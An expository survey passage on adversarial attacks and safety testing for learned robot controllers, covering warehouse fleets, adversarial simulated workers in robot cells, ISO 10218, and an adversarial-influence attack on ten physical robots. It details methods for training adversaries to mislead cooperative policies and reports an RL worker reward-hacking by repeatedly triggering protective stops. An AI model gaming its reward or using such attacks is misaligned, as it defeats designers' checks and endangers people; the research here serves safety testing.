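### From the toy task to people beside real robots

The loading experiment shows that perfect information and physical separation are not enough to protect a learned controller. It can't be used to estimate how often industrial loading robots would fail this way, because it used one small map, one algorithm and networks far smaller than those in current robots. In 2022 the researchers mentioned preliminary results suggesting that the attack also works in several standard control tasks, but Lim and Soh's project page lists no follow-up study. Nobody appears to have repeated the loading experiment.

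They also did not measure how likely an ordinary person would be to stand where the robot freezes, though loitering in a corner is not unusual behaviour. *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (2023) describes a way to measure this for robots that assist people, by training simulated humans to reduce the robot's reward while a second network judges how human their movements look. Existing robust training methods helped, but the search still found natural-looking movements that made the robots fail.

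Newer work with robot arms suggests that a nearby person can cause serious problems even without acting as an adversary. In *HARP-Bench*, Zhou, Zong and colleagues (2026) trained simulated arms to copy demonstrations of household tasks recorded with no one else present. The arms succeeded in 42% of attempts when alone, but in only 14% when a simulated person was doing unrelated work close by. Touching the person counted as a failure, so collisions may explain some of the drop.

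The person's body was not much of a physical obstacle, however. A scripted controller that knew where the objects were, but not where the person was, completed 97% of its attempts without a collision. This resembles the test with masked humanoids and suggests that the sight of the person accounts for much of the learned arms' trouble. It isn't proof, because a person can also hide objects from a camera, and a clumsy learned arm may stray towards the person where a scripted one would not.

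Adding people to the training data helped these arms much less than a better walker had helped the loading robots. Zhou and colleagues trained matching policies on demonstrations with people present, and success beside a person rose only from 14% to 19%. Each policy learned from 300 demonstrations, and an arm that learns from camera images must handle much more variation than a robot that receives two coordinates.

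The robot's behaviour in those demonstrations also matters. For *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 10,000 episodes of people working beside real, remotely controlled robot arms. In an early version of a waste-sorting task, the operators stopped the arms in place whenever a person came near, and the policy trained on those recordings often hit people. After the operators began pulling the arms back instead, the policy learned to get out of the way. The loading robots needed no such examples, because the reward penalised every freeze during training and the right response to the human was always to carry on. In tests on two tasks, policies trained on a mix of recordings with and without people performed best, whether or not a person was present. On one of the tasks, a policy trained only on recordings with people learned to wait for someone to point at the right container,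 and it kept waiting when nobody was there.

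## Warehouse robots that meet teammates they did not train with

Unlike the loading robot, which could safely have ignored the human, a warehouse robot can't ignore the robots around it, because they occupy the aisles it needs and share its work. If developers train such robots as a team, each policy adapts to how the others behave. The team may then perform well while its members do badly with unfamiliar teammates.

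### Habits learned together

*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents' dependence on their training partners and a way to reduce it. In its simplest example, two players each choose whether to work or idle. Both receive 1 point if at least one of them works, but each player who works loses 0.4 points. If one player always works, the other gets 0.6 by working too and 1 by idling. A worker and an idler therefore make a stable pair, and their joint results show no sign of a problem. But if two idlers from different pairs are put together, neither earns anything.

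The same free-riding appeared in a simulated kitchen, where two agents carried onions to a pot on a 5×5 grid. The team gained 1 point for each onion picked up and 10 for each one delivered, while each agent lost 0.2 points per move and 2 per collision. Qu and colleagues trained 30 pairs with independent PPO, in which each agent uses PPO to improve its own return. Training always ended with one agent doing most of the work and the other avoiding movement. They then paired agents from separate runs without further training, a test called cross-play, and scores collapsed when both agents had learned to avoid moving.

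Habits other than free-riding can also cause trouble. Robots that have always passed each other on the right could block a newcomer that passes on the left, although both conventions work equally well.

Training with more partners doesn't necessarily help. Qu and colleagues also trained an agent with a pool of 30 frozen partners, saved at three stages of ten self-play runs. It did worse than agents trained with the researchers' own method, because the self-play runs had settled on similar policies and the new agent learned to free-ride on its partners. Lim and Soh's loading robots had improved after practice with just one human, but that human behaved very differently from the original one.

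### How one stop spreads

A stopped robot causes far more delay in an aisle that is already close to capacity. Suppose robots enter a one-lane aisle every ten seconds, and one of them stops for a minute. Six robots are soon waiting behind it. If robots can leave at five-second intervals once the aisle clears, the queue lasts another minute, and the waiting robots lose about six minutes in total. If they can leave only every eight seconds, the queue lasts another four minutes, and they lose about 15 minutes in total.

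Robots deadlock when each waits for another to move, even though waiting for the way to clear is a sensible rule for one robot. This happens when two robots meet head-on in a one-lane aisle, or when four robots around a block of shelves each need the cell that the next one occupies. A policy without memory may keep waiting indefinitely, as the frozen loading robot may have done, unless it chooses its actions with some randomness. An unexpected turn can also cause a collision if a neighbour has learned to rely on the robot going straight.

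In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, Ahmed (2026) simulated four robots crossing an 8×8 grid. All four used the same network, and each saw only the 5×5 window around it. Normally 95.8% of the robots reached their goals, but only 2.5% did under the strongest attack on their observations. According to Ahmed, one robot's wrong move blocks a neighbour and the team jams. Training on altered observations raised the worst result to 59.2%. Adding a training term that encourages the network to keep its choice of action under random noise raised it to 77.5% and lowered normal success by less than one percentage point.

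The attack altered every robot's observations at every step, using values that no real scene would produce, such as a cell that is one-fifth occupied. It therefore belongs with the older attacks on sensor data, and these figures don't measure the damage that one badly behaved robot can do. The attack still illustrates a risk of sharing one network across a fleet, because a situation that causes one robot to choose badly will affect any other robot that observes the same thing.

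### Training with a hostile stand-in

Qu and colleagues' remedy, strategic risk aversion, prepares a robot for partners that behave somewhat worse than its actual ones. Let $x_i$ be the robot's own strategy, $x_{-i}$ its partners' strategies, and $U_i$ the expected shared reward minus the robot's own costs. The robot maximises

$$U_i^{\tau}(x_i, x_{-i}) = \min_{p}\left[\,U_i(x_i, p) + \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}(p, x_{-i})\right].$$

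Here $p$ is an imaginary behaviour for the partners, and the minimum selects the one that is worst for the robot after a penalty. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when $p$ matches the partners' real behaviour and grows as the two become more different. When $\tau$ is close to zero, differences are penalised so heavily that the robot just maximises its average. As $\tau$ grows, the imaginary partner can become more hostile.

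If $u(b)$ is the robot's payoff when its partners take action $b$, the minimum equals

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\log \sum_b x_{-i}(b)\, e^{-\tau u(b)}.$$

In a hypothetical example, a robot can take a narrow aisle or a detour. The aisle is worth 10 points if the robot's partner keeps moving and nothing if the partner stops, which happens 1% of the time. The detour is always worth 8 points.

| $\tau$ | Chance that the imaginary partner stops | Value of the aisle | Better route |
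|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1% | 9.90 | aisle |
| 0.1 | 2.7% | 9.83 | aisle |
| 0.5 | 60% | 8.19 | aisle |
| 1 | 99.6% | 4.60 | detour |

If the real partner never stopped, the KL divergence would be infinite for any imaginary partner that did, so the aisle would be worth 10 at every $\tau$. The objective therefore exaggerates bad behaviour that partners occasionally show, but cannot introduce behaviour they never show. The training method reduces this limitation with a bonus for randomness, which keeps some probability on every action.

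Finding the minimum exactly is impractical for neural networks. Qu and colleagues' algorithm, Strategically Risk-averse Policy Optimization (SRPO), instead trains an adversary network alongside each agent to stand in for its partners during training. The agent learns with PPO to raise its own return, while the adversary learns to lower that return, subject to the KL penalty for departing from the real partners' current policies. The humanoid adversaries were not penalised for behaving strangely.

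The penalty matters because an unrestricted adversary can sabotage a cooperative task. Qu and colleagues note that training against such an adversary is often unstable and produces overcautious policies. *Robust And Diverse Multi-agent Learning Via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) instead requires the adversary's policy to be the best response to some possible partner. A robot that passes on the left meets this requirement because it does well with others that pass on the left, but a robot that only sabotages the shared task should not.

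An idler has the most to lose if its partner stops working, so risk aversion gives it a reason to work. For two-player games like the one with workers and idlers, Qu and colleagues prove that if $\tau > C/\delta^2$, where $C$ depends on the game, the players' costs differ by at most $\delta$ in every equilibrium. In the kitchen, free-riding disappeared once $\tau$ was large enough. Agents trained with SRPO also earned more reward than those trained with independent PPO, and did about as well with unfamiliar partners as with the ones they trained with.

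Being cautious about a partner can improve the result for both robots. In another of Qu and colleagues' examples, two robots push an object with a combined force that should equal 1, and each is penalised for its own effort. At equilibrium, each pushes with an average force of $1/(3-\tau\epsilon)$, where $\tau$ sets how risk-averse the robots are and $\epsilon$ sets how random their actions are. Without risk aversion, each supplies a third and the total falls short. When $\tau\epsilon = 0.5$, each supplies 0.4, which is the best equal split for both. When $\tau\epsilon = 1$, the total reaches 1, but the extra effort leaves both worse off than with no risk aversion.

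These benefits depend on one robot being able to make up for another. Suppose instead that a load needs two robots to lift it. Each robot gains 1 point if the load is lifted and loses 0.4 points in effort by trying. With a partner that helps 90% of the time, trying to lift is worth 0.5 points on average. The formula with $\tau = 10$ gives it a value of −0.17, so the robot would leave the load on the floor. The theorem doesn't rule this out, since two idle robots have equal costs. *The Price Of Paranoia* (2026) reports a similar problem with a different objective, which penalises uncertainty in the return itself. When partners were unreliable, that objective made cooperation less stable than ordinary training did, because cooperating was the riskier choice.

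### From four robots to ten

Qu and colleagues tested SRPO in the Multi-Robot Warehouse simulator, where robots earn reward by delivering requested shelves. They trained teams of four in a small warehouse. Each robot received 71 numbers describing part of the scene. The researchers added a bonus of 0.01 for first picking up a requested shelf. They ran each method ten times, with 20 million interactions per run. All the robots in a run shared one policy, and in SRPO runs they also shared one adversary, with $\tau = 20$.

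The researchers then tested all 20 policies in every pairing, without further training, and enlarged the teams to ten robots. In the original teams of four, SRPO matched the returns of independent PPO. In teams of ten it earned much higher returns, both when every robot used the same policy and when the team mixed policies from separate runs.

In the test with a single shared policy, the robots faced no unfamiliar policies, but each had nine neighbours instead of three. The result suggests that some of SRPO's advantage in mixed teams of ten may come from coping better with crowding rather than with unfamiliar teammates. Preparing for a partner that stops or turns at a bad moment could plausibly help with both.

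Returns mainly reflect deliveries, so they don't measure how much of the improvement came from fewer collisions, shorter queues or less idling. Qu and colleagues' theorems don't cover this simulator, so the evidence that SRPO helps here is the ten runs per method. Ten runs is reasonable for an experiment of this kind, but all of them used one small warehouse design.

SRPO did not make the warehouse robots do worse in their original teams, but that may not hold for other tasks either. In a simulated game of tag, chasers trained in pairs with SRPO did slightly worse with their own partners than chasers trained with independent PPO, but better with new partners and against a runner they had not met.

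### Unfamiliar, faulty and hostile partners

An unfamiliar partner may be trying to deliver shelves as well as it can, but with different habits. The warehouse experiment tests a narrow version of this case. The unfamiliar partners had the same network design, reward and training warehouse, and differed only in their random seeds and in which of the two methods trained them. Robots from different manufacturers would differ much more.

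A faulty robot might stop because a wheel is failing or turn because it misreads its position. Its errors can do serious damage, but they aren't timed to do the most harm, so the average loss is a fair guide to the harm. The warehouse experiment included no such robot. Qu and colleagues' closest test was a different task, in which language models solved school mathematics problems by debating with a partner. When the partner was a small model with no training for the task, one model answered 67.1% of problems correctly after SRPO training and 58.7% after independent PPO. For the most accurate model, the figures were 91.7% and 90.1%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the results may not carry over to warehouses, because ignoring a bad answer is easier than getting round a robot in a one-lane aisle.

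A deliberate adversary looks for the worst case. It could wait at the junction where it causes the longest queue, and move only when that would do more harm. Neither Qu and colleagues nor Ahmed trained a robot to sabotage a finished fleet, and both worked in simulators rather than operating warehouses. SRPO includes an adversary, but it takes part in training and is penalised for straying from normal behaviour, so it doesn't show how a finished fleet would handle deliberate sabotage. A proper test would freeze the trained fleet, then train a new robot with a reward for every delivery the others fail to make and no penalty for odd behaviour. The retrained humanoid runner's losses to a new adversary are a good reason to run that test before calling the fleet robust.

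The test would also need a baseline, because a robot parked across the only aisle stops any fleet, however well trained. Comparing the learned fleet with a conventional route planner facing the same saboteur would give a rough idea of how much of the loss came from the learned policy.

### Jams in working fleets

Real fleets can jam without any adversary. According to The News International's *Nissan's factory robots got stuck in their own traffic jam* (2026), dispatching software at Nissan's plant in Smyrna, Tennessee, caused a pile-up by sending two mobile robots to the same spot at the same time. The plant's body and stamping director said that the robots themselves were fine and that the difficulty was connecting their software to Nissan's systems for material flow and equipment control. The incident is therefore not evidence about learned policies.

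A jam reported the same week had a similar cause. ABC11's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports that several Coco delivery robots crowded a pavement as they left their station for the day. Coco blamed a deployment error that made them all reroute at once.

Factories already mix robots from different makers. OTTO Motors, which made the Smyrna robots, describes another car plant where nine of its machines work among vehicles from other suppliers. Unlike in the simulated warehouse, shared software there coordinates the vehicles' missions and manages their traffic, so the robots don't have to predict each other's behaviour. Such software can make one of two deadlocked robots back up, but the Smyrna pile-up began with an error at that same level of control.

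## Robot cells searched by simulated workers who provoke accidents

Factory robot arms mostly work in cells, where fences and sensors keep people away from the moving arm or slow the arm when someone approaches. Before a new cell goes into service, its designers must carry out a hazard analysis to look for ways the cell could injure someone. They rely largely on experience and checklists, so they can overlook an accident that takes an unusual combination of movements. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, put a simulated worker into a computer model of the cell and rewarded it when its actions led to its own injury.

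This worker is an adversary, like the humanoid that lay down in front of the runner, but it targets the whole cell. The robots in these cells followed fixed programs, and conventional safety devices stopped or slowed them. The flaws were in the layout of the cells and the settings of those devices, not in a learned policy. The experiments therefore show how well a simulated adversary can find accidents, but they provide no direct evidence about neural networks.

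### Protective stops and force limits

A protective stop is an automatic halt that a safety device triggers when a person or object comes too close. The device may be a laser scanner that monitors an area of floor, a light curtain across an entrance, or a pressure-sensitive mat. The sensor takes time to respond, and the arm takes time to brake. Suppose these delays add up to half a second. A worker walking at 1.6 metres per second, the approach speed used in the safety standards, covers 0.8 metres in that time. The edge of the detection zone must therefore be at least that far from the robot's path, plus an allowance for the worker's outstretched arm.

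Other cells permit contact as long as it is mild. ISO/TS 15066, a specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives limits on force and pressure for each region of the body. A designer can meet them by limiting the robot's speed, but a speed acceptable for a blow to the arm may be too high for a blow to the head. A robot carrying a heavy part also hits harder than an empty one moving at the same speed.

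### Scoring danger

Huck and colleagues define the set of unsafe states as

$$U = \{\, s \mid d_{HR} = 0,\ F_{\text{coll}} > F_{\max} \,\}.$$

Here $d_{HR}$ is the distance between human and robot, $F_{\text{coll}}$ is the estimated collision force, and $F_{\max}$ is the ISO/TS 15066 limit for the body part struck. Touching a stationary robot doesn't count, nor does a light knock.

Unsafe states are rare, so a worker that earned a reward only for reaching one would get little guidance. Every state therefore also has a danger score $c_D$:

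- If the worker and robot are touching, the score is $F_{\text{coll}}/F_{\max}$.
- If they are within 1.5 metres of each other but not touching, the program estimates the force with which their closest parts would collide, divides it by the limit and multiplies the result by $e^{-d_{HR}}$. The score cannot exceed 1.
- If they are farther apart, or a barrier separates them completely, the score is 0.01.

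A sequence of movements ends when it reaches an unsafe state, which earns a fixed reward, or after eight movements, which brings a penalty of $-1/c_D$. If the nearest part of the robot would strike with 1.2 times the permitted force, a worker who finishes one metre away has a score $c_D$ of $1.2 \times e^{-1} = 0.44$ and loses 2.3 points. A worker who finishes half a metre away loses 1.4 points, and one who finishes far from the robot loses 100. The penalty thus draws the worker towards the robot even before any accident has happened.

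### Searching the tree of movements

At each step the worker combines one of six walking movements, such as going forward or turning left by 45 degrees, with one of six postures, such as bending forward. That makes 36 combined movements, each lasting 0.2 seconds. There are $36^8$ possible sequences of eight movements, or about 2.8 trillion, which is far too many to simulate.

Monte Carlo tree search concentrates on the promising ones. The program builds a tree in which each branch is a movement and each node is the state that results. Every sequence begins from the same starting state, and the search proceeds as follows:

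1. At a node that it has visited $N(s)$ times, the program tries a new random movement if it has so far tried fewer than $kN(s)^\alpha$ there, where $k$ and $\alpha$ are constants. With $k = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, it would try about ten different movements in 100 visits.
2. Otherwise it repeats the earlier movement $a$ with the highest value of
$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{N(s)}{N(s,a)}},$$
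where $Q(s,a)$ is the average reward that followed this movement, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the program has chosen it, and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours movements that it has seldom tried.
3. When it reaches a new node, it chooses the remaining movements at random.
4. It then uses the result to update the averages along the path it took.

The 36 movements don't include arm movements. Giving the worker even ten arm positions to choose from at each step would multiply the number of sequences by 100 million. Whenever the robot is close enough, the program instead tries many positions of a jointed arm within human limits and checks whether any of them touches the robot without passing through a fence or other obstacle. A sphere around the wrist represents the hand. This check allows the program to find accidents in which the worker reaches through an opening or around a barrier.

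The method is deliberately conservative. For example, it ignores the direction of the robot's motion, so it can count a contact as dangerous even when the arm is moving away. Someone must therefore replay each accident and decide whether it could happen in reality.

### Six cells with planted flaws

Huck and colleagues tested the method on six simulated cells, each with one deliberate flaw. People who had not helped develop the method designed the cells, which reduced the risk of making the flaws too easy to find. Tree search and random search each had ten runs per cell, with a limit of 320 sequences, or iterations, per run. The table gives the average number of iterations needed to find the flaw, with the number of failed runs in brackets.

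| Cell | Planted flaw | Tree search | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety fence | The opening for a conveyor belt is too close to the robot's path | 16.3 | 37.4 |
| Sensor mat | The mat covers the front of the cell but not the sides | 131.6 (1) | 203.4 (4) |
| Work at a table | The reduced speed is safe for the arms and body but not the head | 83.1 | 115.8 (1) |
| Light curtain | At one point on its path, the robot is within reach before it can slow down | 14.9 | 28.5 |
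| Two robots | Each laser scanner stops only one of the robots | 69.4 | 174.3 (2) |
| Heavy workpiece | The speed limit ignores the weight of the part | 24.6 | 71.1 |

Tree search missed the flaw in one of its 60 runs, and random search in seven. Results varied a great deal between runs, so the difference in any one cell could be partly luck. But tree search was faster on average in all six cells, which would happen only about one time in 64 if the two methods were equally good.

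An earlier test supports this result. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2020), in *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems*, planted three flaws in one cell and gave the worker 30 movements. The basic tree search found the flaw in 28 of 30 runs, and random search found it in 14 of 30.

Some of the flaws were easy to find. In the light-curtain cell, random search needed fewer than 30 attempts on average to cause an accident. Real design errors may be much harder to find.

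### Two robots and two scanners

In the fifth cell, two robots work in parallel, each with its own laser scanner zone. When a worker steps into one zone, that zone's robot stops and the other keeps running. The accident happens when the worker stands in the first robot's zone and reaches across to the second robot, whose scanner has not detected anyone.

Both scanners work as designed. The designer assumed that a person standing in a zone could be hurt only by that zone's robot, but an arm can reach from one zone into the other. A checklist that covers each robot separately could easily miss this problem. Making either scanner stop both robots would fix it but interrupt the work more often.

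Tree search found this flaw in all ten runs, after an average of 69.4 iterations. Random search needed 174.3 on average and missed it in two runs. A full sequence lasts 1.6 seconds, so these averages correspond to less than two minutes of simulated movement for tree search and less than five for random search.

Unlike the humanoid runner, the second robot doesn't respond to its adversary, because its safety system has not detected anyone. A worker who walks round the sensor mat also goes undetected. In the light-curtain cell, the safety system detects the worker but responds too late.

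### When the search finds nothing

A search like this is a falsification test, meaning that it looks for a counterexample to the claim that the cell is safe. One realistic accident disproves the claim, but a search that finds none doesn't prove it. Suppose a fraction $p$ of all possible sequences ends in an accident. The chance that 320 random sequences all miss it is

$$(1-p)^{320},$$

which is still 5% when $p$ is about 0.93%. In a cell with 2.8 trillion possible sequences, that would leave about 26 billion dangerous ones.

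Even this weak guarantee doesn't apply to tree search, because its sequences are not independent. In its one failed run in the sensor-mat cell, the worker had learned to reach round the fence and touch the robot where the force stayed below the limit. A contact at 95% of the limit loses only 1.05 points, so the search settled on that contact and missed a harder collision elsewhere. Tree search can also keep finding one accident while missing another, which is a serious drawback in a cell with several flaws.

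The starting point also limits the search. In eight movements the worker can walk at most 2.56 metres, so a hazard on the far side of a large cell is out of reach. The analyst has to start the worker in several sensible places, which brings back some of the human judgement that the method was meant to supplement.

Formal verification checks a mathematical model of the system against safety rules and can cover every case in that model. But such models usually simplify geometry, braking and human movement, and the two-robot accident depends on those details. Huck and colleagues therefore see simulated workers as a supplement to existing hazard analysis.

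### Slips at work and a mobile robot

*Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) searches for accidents caused by a worker's mistakes in a routine. The worker fetches a part, waits for a mobile robot to pass, and puts the part in front of a robot arm. Six steps with four possible actions each give 4,096 sequences, but only 266 are possible, since a worker cannot, for example, put down a part they are not holding.

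The program simulated the action sequences closest to the planned routine first, counting each omitted, added, substituted or swapped action as one error. It then varied the worker's speed and the part's position to make the riskiest sequences more dangerous. With 500 simulations, this search found an average of 34 dangerous sequences, compared with 26.7 for random search. With 300 simulations, it found slightly fewer than random search (16.9 against 17.2), but they contained an average of 2.6 errors instead of 3.0. Sequences with fewer errors are probably more useful to find, because workers are more likely to perform them.

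A later study by Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, comes closer to the earlier experiments with adversarial policies. They used PPO to train the worker against the real control software of a mobile robot that delivers parts in a car factory. The software was still not a learned policy. It planned each move using a model of the robot's motion and a prediction of the worker's path, and laser scanners could override it with a protective stop.

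At first the worker earned points at every step for being near the moving robot, and between 100 and 200 points for a collision. It often avoided colliding and instead walked in front of the robot until the scanner stopped it, stepped aside so that the robot restarted, and repeated this until time ran out. This could earn more than a collision, which would have ended the run. One metre from the moving robot, each step was worth $e^{-1} = 0.37$ points, so about 270 such steps earned as much as the mildest collision, ignoring discounting. Exploiting a badly chosen reward in this way is called reward hacking. Deliberately triggering a machine's caution can also be an attack, but this test was meant to find collisions.

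Huck and colleagues then rewarded the worker only for the riskiest moment of each sequence, and the behaviour disappeared. The new worker caused more collisions than random search in 24 of 27 comparisons, while the old one did so in 19. It caused one accident by exploiting a gap between the scanner fields.

Finding more collisions did not mean finding many more types of collision. The researchers sorted collisions into nine types by features such as speed, direction and whether the scanner had triggered. With scanners fitted, no method found all nine from any starting position, although some types may have been impossible from some positions. In one set-up, random search found seven types and the new worker found only five. A tester looking for as many types as possible would therefore do better to run both.

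### The 2025 safety standards

ISO 10218 is the main international standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete cell. ISO published new editions of both in February 2025, replacing the 2011 editions. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, Part 1 grew from 50 pages to 95 and Part 2 from 72 to 223.

In the new Part 1, ISO (2025) divides robots into two safety classes, specifies a test of the maximum force that robots in the first class can exert, and adds cybersecurity requirements. In Part 2, ISO (2025) incorporates most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 and drops the term "collaborative robot", on the grounds that only a whole application can be shown to be collaborative. In the two-robot cell, for example, both robots and both scanners work correctly, and the danger comes from how they are arranged.

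ISO (2016) still lists ISO/TS 15066 as current, though due for revision. According to *Collaborative Safety*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, work on a replacement that will cover the limits for physical contact starts in June 2025. For real cells, ISO/PAS 5672:2023 standardises how to measure contact forces and pressures (Fraunhofer IFF, *Human-Robot Collaboration*).

Part 2 covers hazards that arise when the cell is used as intended or misused in specified ways that are "reasonably foreseeable by the integrator", the company that puts the cell together. Leaning across to the wrong robot, perhaps to pick up a dropped part, seems to fit that description. The standard does not cover hazards from the movement of mobile platforms that carry robots, so other rules would apply to the delivery robot's driving.

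Neither part has a clause devoted to machine learning, and ISO does not list it among the main changes. The general requirements apply to any kind of controller, but foreseeable misuse is harder to judge when the controller is learned. An integrator can easily foresee that someone will loiter in a corner, but it is much harder to foresee that this will make the robot freeze, as it did Lim and Soh's loading robot, because loitering does not look like misuse.

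### Cells with learned controllers

The search requires no knowledge of how a robot chooses its movements. Huck and colleagues suggest that it could help with components that are hard to inspect, such as neural networks, but none of their four studies tested one. Some of the results would still apply to robots with learned policies. If the two robots ran such policies, the scanners would leave the same gap, and a worker could still reach across it.

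A learned policy could also increase the existing danger. A programmed arm repeats its path, and in the light-curtain cell a worker could reach it too soon at only one point. A learned policy may move the arm somewhere it never went during testing, so the designer would have to base safety distances on everywhere the arm can physically go.

The search would need changes. It checks where the worker's arm could reach, but does not move the arm in the simulation. That is reasonable when the robot follows a program and its scanners monitor the floor, because the arm's position would not alter the robot's behaviour. A policy that uses camera images might respond to a raised arm, so the simulation would have to include the arm's movement. Huck and colleagues also assume that the same worker behaviour always produces the same response, because industrial robots are usually pre-programmed. A policy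 that chooses actions with some randomness would break that assumption, so each sequence of worker actions would need several runs.

The definition of an unsafe state would also need to be broader. It includes only forceful contact, so a robot that froze or delivered parts to the wrong place would count as safe. Finding such failures would require rewarding the simulated worker for missed deliveries, as one would reward a saboteur in a warehouse fleet.

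When the search found a collision, testers could check whether the policy's reaction to the worker had contributed by replaying the worker's movements beside an arm that repeats a motion recorded with nobody nearby. If the collision still happened, retraining the policy would be the wrong repair, because the safeguards fail even when the arm ignores the worker. If it didn't, retraining might help, but the new policy would need a new search, as with the humanoid runner. That search could be slow, since runs with the improved reward in the mobile robot study took between 20 and 53 hours on average, depending on the set-up.

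## Ten physical robots misled by one member of the group

The fallen blocker, the loitering bystander and the factory workers were all simulated. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) ran a trained adversary on one of ten physical robots. To their knowledge, this was the first real-world evaluation of an adversarial policy. The other nine robots had learned to gather in one place. In the outcome the researchers photographed, eight of them did so, and the ninth joined the adversary instead.

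### The gathering task

The robots were e-puck2s, small two-wheeled machines common in teaching and research, in a walled arena two metres square. Their task, rendezvous, is to meet at any point in the arena. At each step the team's reward is

$$r = -\sum_{i<j} \lVert p_i - p_j \rVert \;-\; 0.001 \sum_i \lVert a_i \rVert ,$$

where $p_i$ is the position of robot $i$ and $a_i$ is its command to its wheels. The first sum adds up the distances between all 45 pairs of robots. The second is a small penalty for extreme commands.

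Each robot observes the distance and direction to every other robot, and which way that robot is facing relative to it. The victims learned in simulation with a version of PPO for teams. Li, Guo and colleagues then froze their policies and replaced one robot's policy with an adversary that earned more reward the farther apart the ten robots were.

Like the warehouse robots, the victims can't ignore their neighbours, including the adversary, because they have to use their neighbours' positions to meet them.

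### Why following the group can look like influence

An adversary rewarded only for distance has difficulty finding an effective strategy, because its nine victims respond to one another as well as to the adversary. Li, Guo and colleagues therefore also rewarded it for influencing the victims' actions.

A common measure of influence is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one agent's action reduces uncertainty about another's. For the adversary's current action $a_\alpha$ and a victim's next action $a_\nu$, it is

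$$I(a_\alpha; a_\nu) = H(a_\nu) - H(a_\nu \mid a_\alpha).$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Both terms are also conditioned on the current state and the victims' current actions, which the formula leaves out for brevity.

Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it doesn't distinguish leading from following. If the group is about to turn left and the adversary turns left too, its action predicts theirs well, and the mutual information rises even though the adversary hasn't influenced the group. Following is also easier than leading, because the adversary is still learning while the victims' policies are fixed.

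Li, Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a victim that goes left 20% of the time and right 80% of the time, whatever the adversary does. Their mutual information is zero if the adversary acts independently, but it reaches 0.72 bits, the maximum possible here, if the adversary always matches the victim's move, even though it has not influenced the victim. In simulated battles, adding a reward for mutual information often made the attack weaker than using no influence reward, and giving that reward more weight weakened the attack further.

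The term responsible is $H(a_\nu \mid a_\alpha)$, which an adversary can shrink by conforming. The researchers dropped it and kept $H(a_\nu)$, the uncertainty about the victim's next action after averaging over the adversary's possible actions. In the example with the unresponsive victim, $H(a_\nu)$ stays at 0.72 bits whatever the adversary does, so the bonus gives the adversary no reason to prefer one action to another.

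### A target action for every victim

The attacker cannot read the victims' networks, so it has to estimate how they respond. It trains a model $p_\phi$ on recorded episodes to predict each victim's next action from the current state and everyone's current actions. It then averages the prediction for victim $i$ over the actions that its own policy $\pi_\alpha$ might choose:

$$\bar{p}_i = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{a} \sim \pi_\alpha}\left[\, p_\phi(a_{\nu,i} \mid s, \tilde{a}, a_\nu)\,\right].$$

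Suppose the model gives a victim a 60% chance of turning away from the group if the adversary backs off slowly, and a 10% chance if the adversary stays put. If the adversary backs off 30% of the time, the average chance is 25%. If it backs off 90% of the time, the average is 55%.

Rewarding uncertainty alone would push the victims towards random behaviour, and nine slightly erratic robots may still meet. Li, Guo and colleagues therefore trained a second learner, the "targeted adversarial oracle", to propose a harmful action for each victim at each step. The oracle observes the whole scene but controls no robot. It learns by PPO from the attack reward, so its proposals adapt to what the adversary can bring about. In one simulated battle, it proposed definite target actions for two easily influenced victims and more scattered ones for a third that responded less.

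The adversary's full reward is

$$r_\alpha + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{9} d(\bar{p}_i,\, a_{\tau,i}),$$

where $r_\alpha$ is the attack reward, $a_{\tau,i}$ is the oracle's target for victim $i$, and $d$ measures how well the averaged prediction fits that target. For robots with continuous wheel speeds, $d$ is the probability density that the prediction gives to the target action. This is the measure of one-way influence. Its weight $\lambda$ was 0.003 in the gathering task. With $\lambda = 0$ the method reduces to the attack that Gleave and colleagues used on the humanoids, so a comparison with that attack shows what the influence term adds.

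In simulation, the full method was the strongest attack in 10 of 12 other tasks. Six of the 12 were battles in the computer game StarCraft II, and the other six used simulated bodies whose joints several policies control together. In one battle, the victims split into two groups that reached the enemy at different times, and they failed to concentrate their fire.

### Ten trials in the arena

The researchers transferred the frozen policies from the simulator to the robots and ran each attack ten times. They placed the robots by hand on crosses projected onto the floor, so every attack started from the same ten layouts. The table gives the attack scores, with higher scores meaning that the robots were farther apart.

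| Attack | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for distance only, as in Gleave and colleagues' method | 47.59 | 4.53 |
| Added pressure on the observations that victims are most sensitive to | 47.56 | 4.21 |
| Added reward for lowering the victims' estimated return | 47.81 | 5.07 |
| One-way influence with target actions | 53.24 | 2.81 |

The new attack scored 5.43 higher than the best rival on average, or about 11%. Li, Guo and colleagues compared the attacks layout by layout, and their test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of about 2.4 to 8.5 for that difference. The advantage is therefore unlikely to be due to lucky starting positions, but its size is uncertain because there were only ten trials.

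### Leaving and luring

The score has an obvious weakness as a measure of misdirection, because an adversary can raise it just by driving away. Suppose the victims gather at one point and the adversary stops at a distance $D$ from them. If $k$ of the nine victims join the adversary, the distances between all pairs add up to

$$(9-k)(k+1)\,D.$$

The total would be zero if all ten robots gathered, but it is $9D$ even when none are lured. Luring one robot raises it to $16D$, and luring two raises it to $21D$.

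The rival attacks seem to have achieved only the first of these. According to Li, Guo and colleagues, the victims gathered as usual under those attacks while the adversary moved away. The three rivals' scores are also almost identical, as expected if their adversaries behaved in much the same way. Those scores are therefore a rough baseline for an adversary that merely leaves, and only the new attack's margin over them could reflect misdirection.

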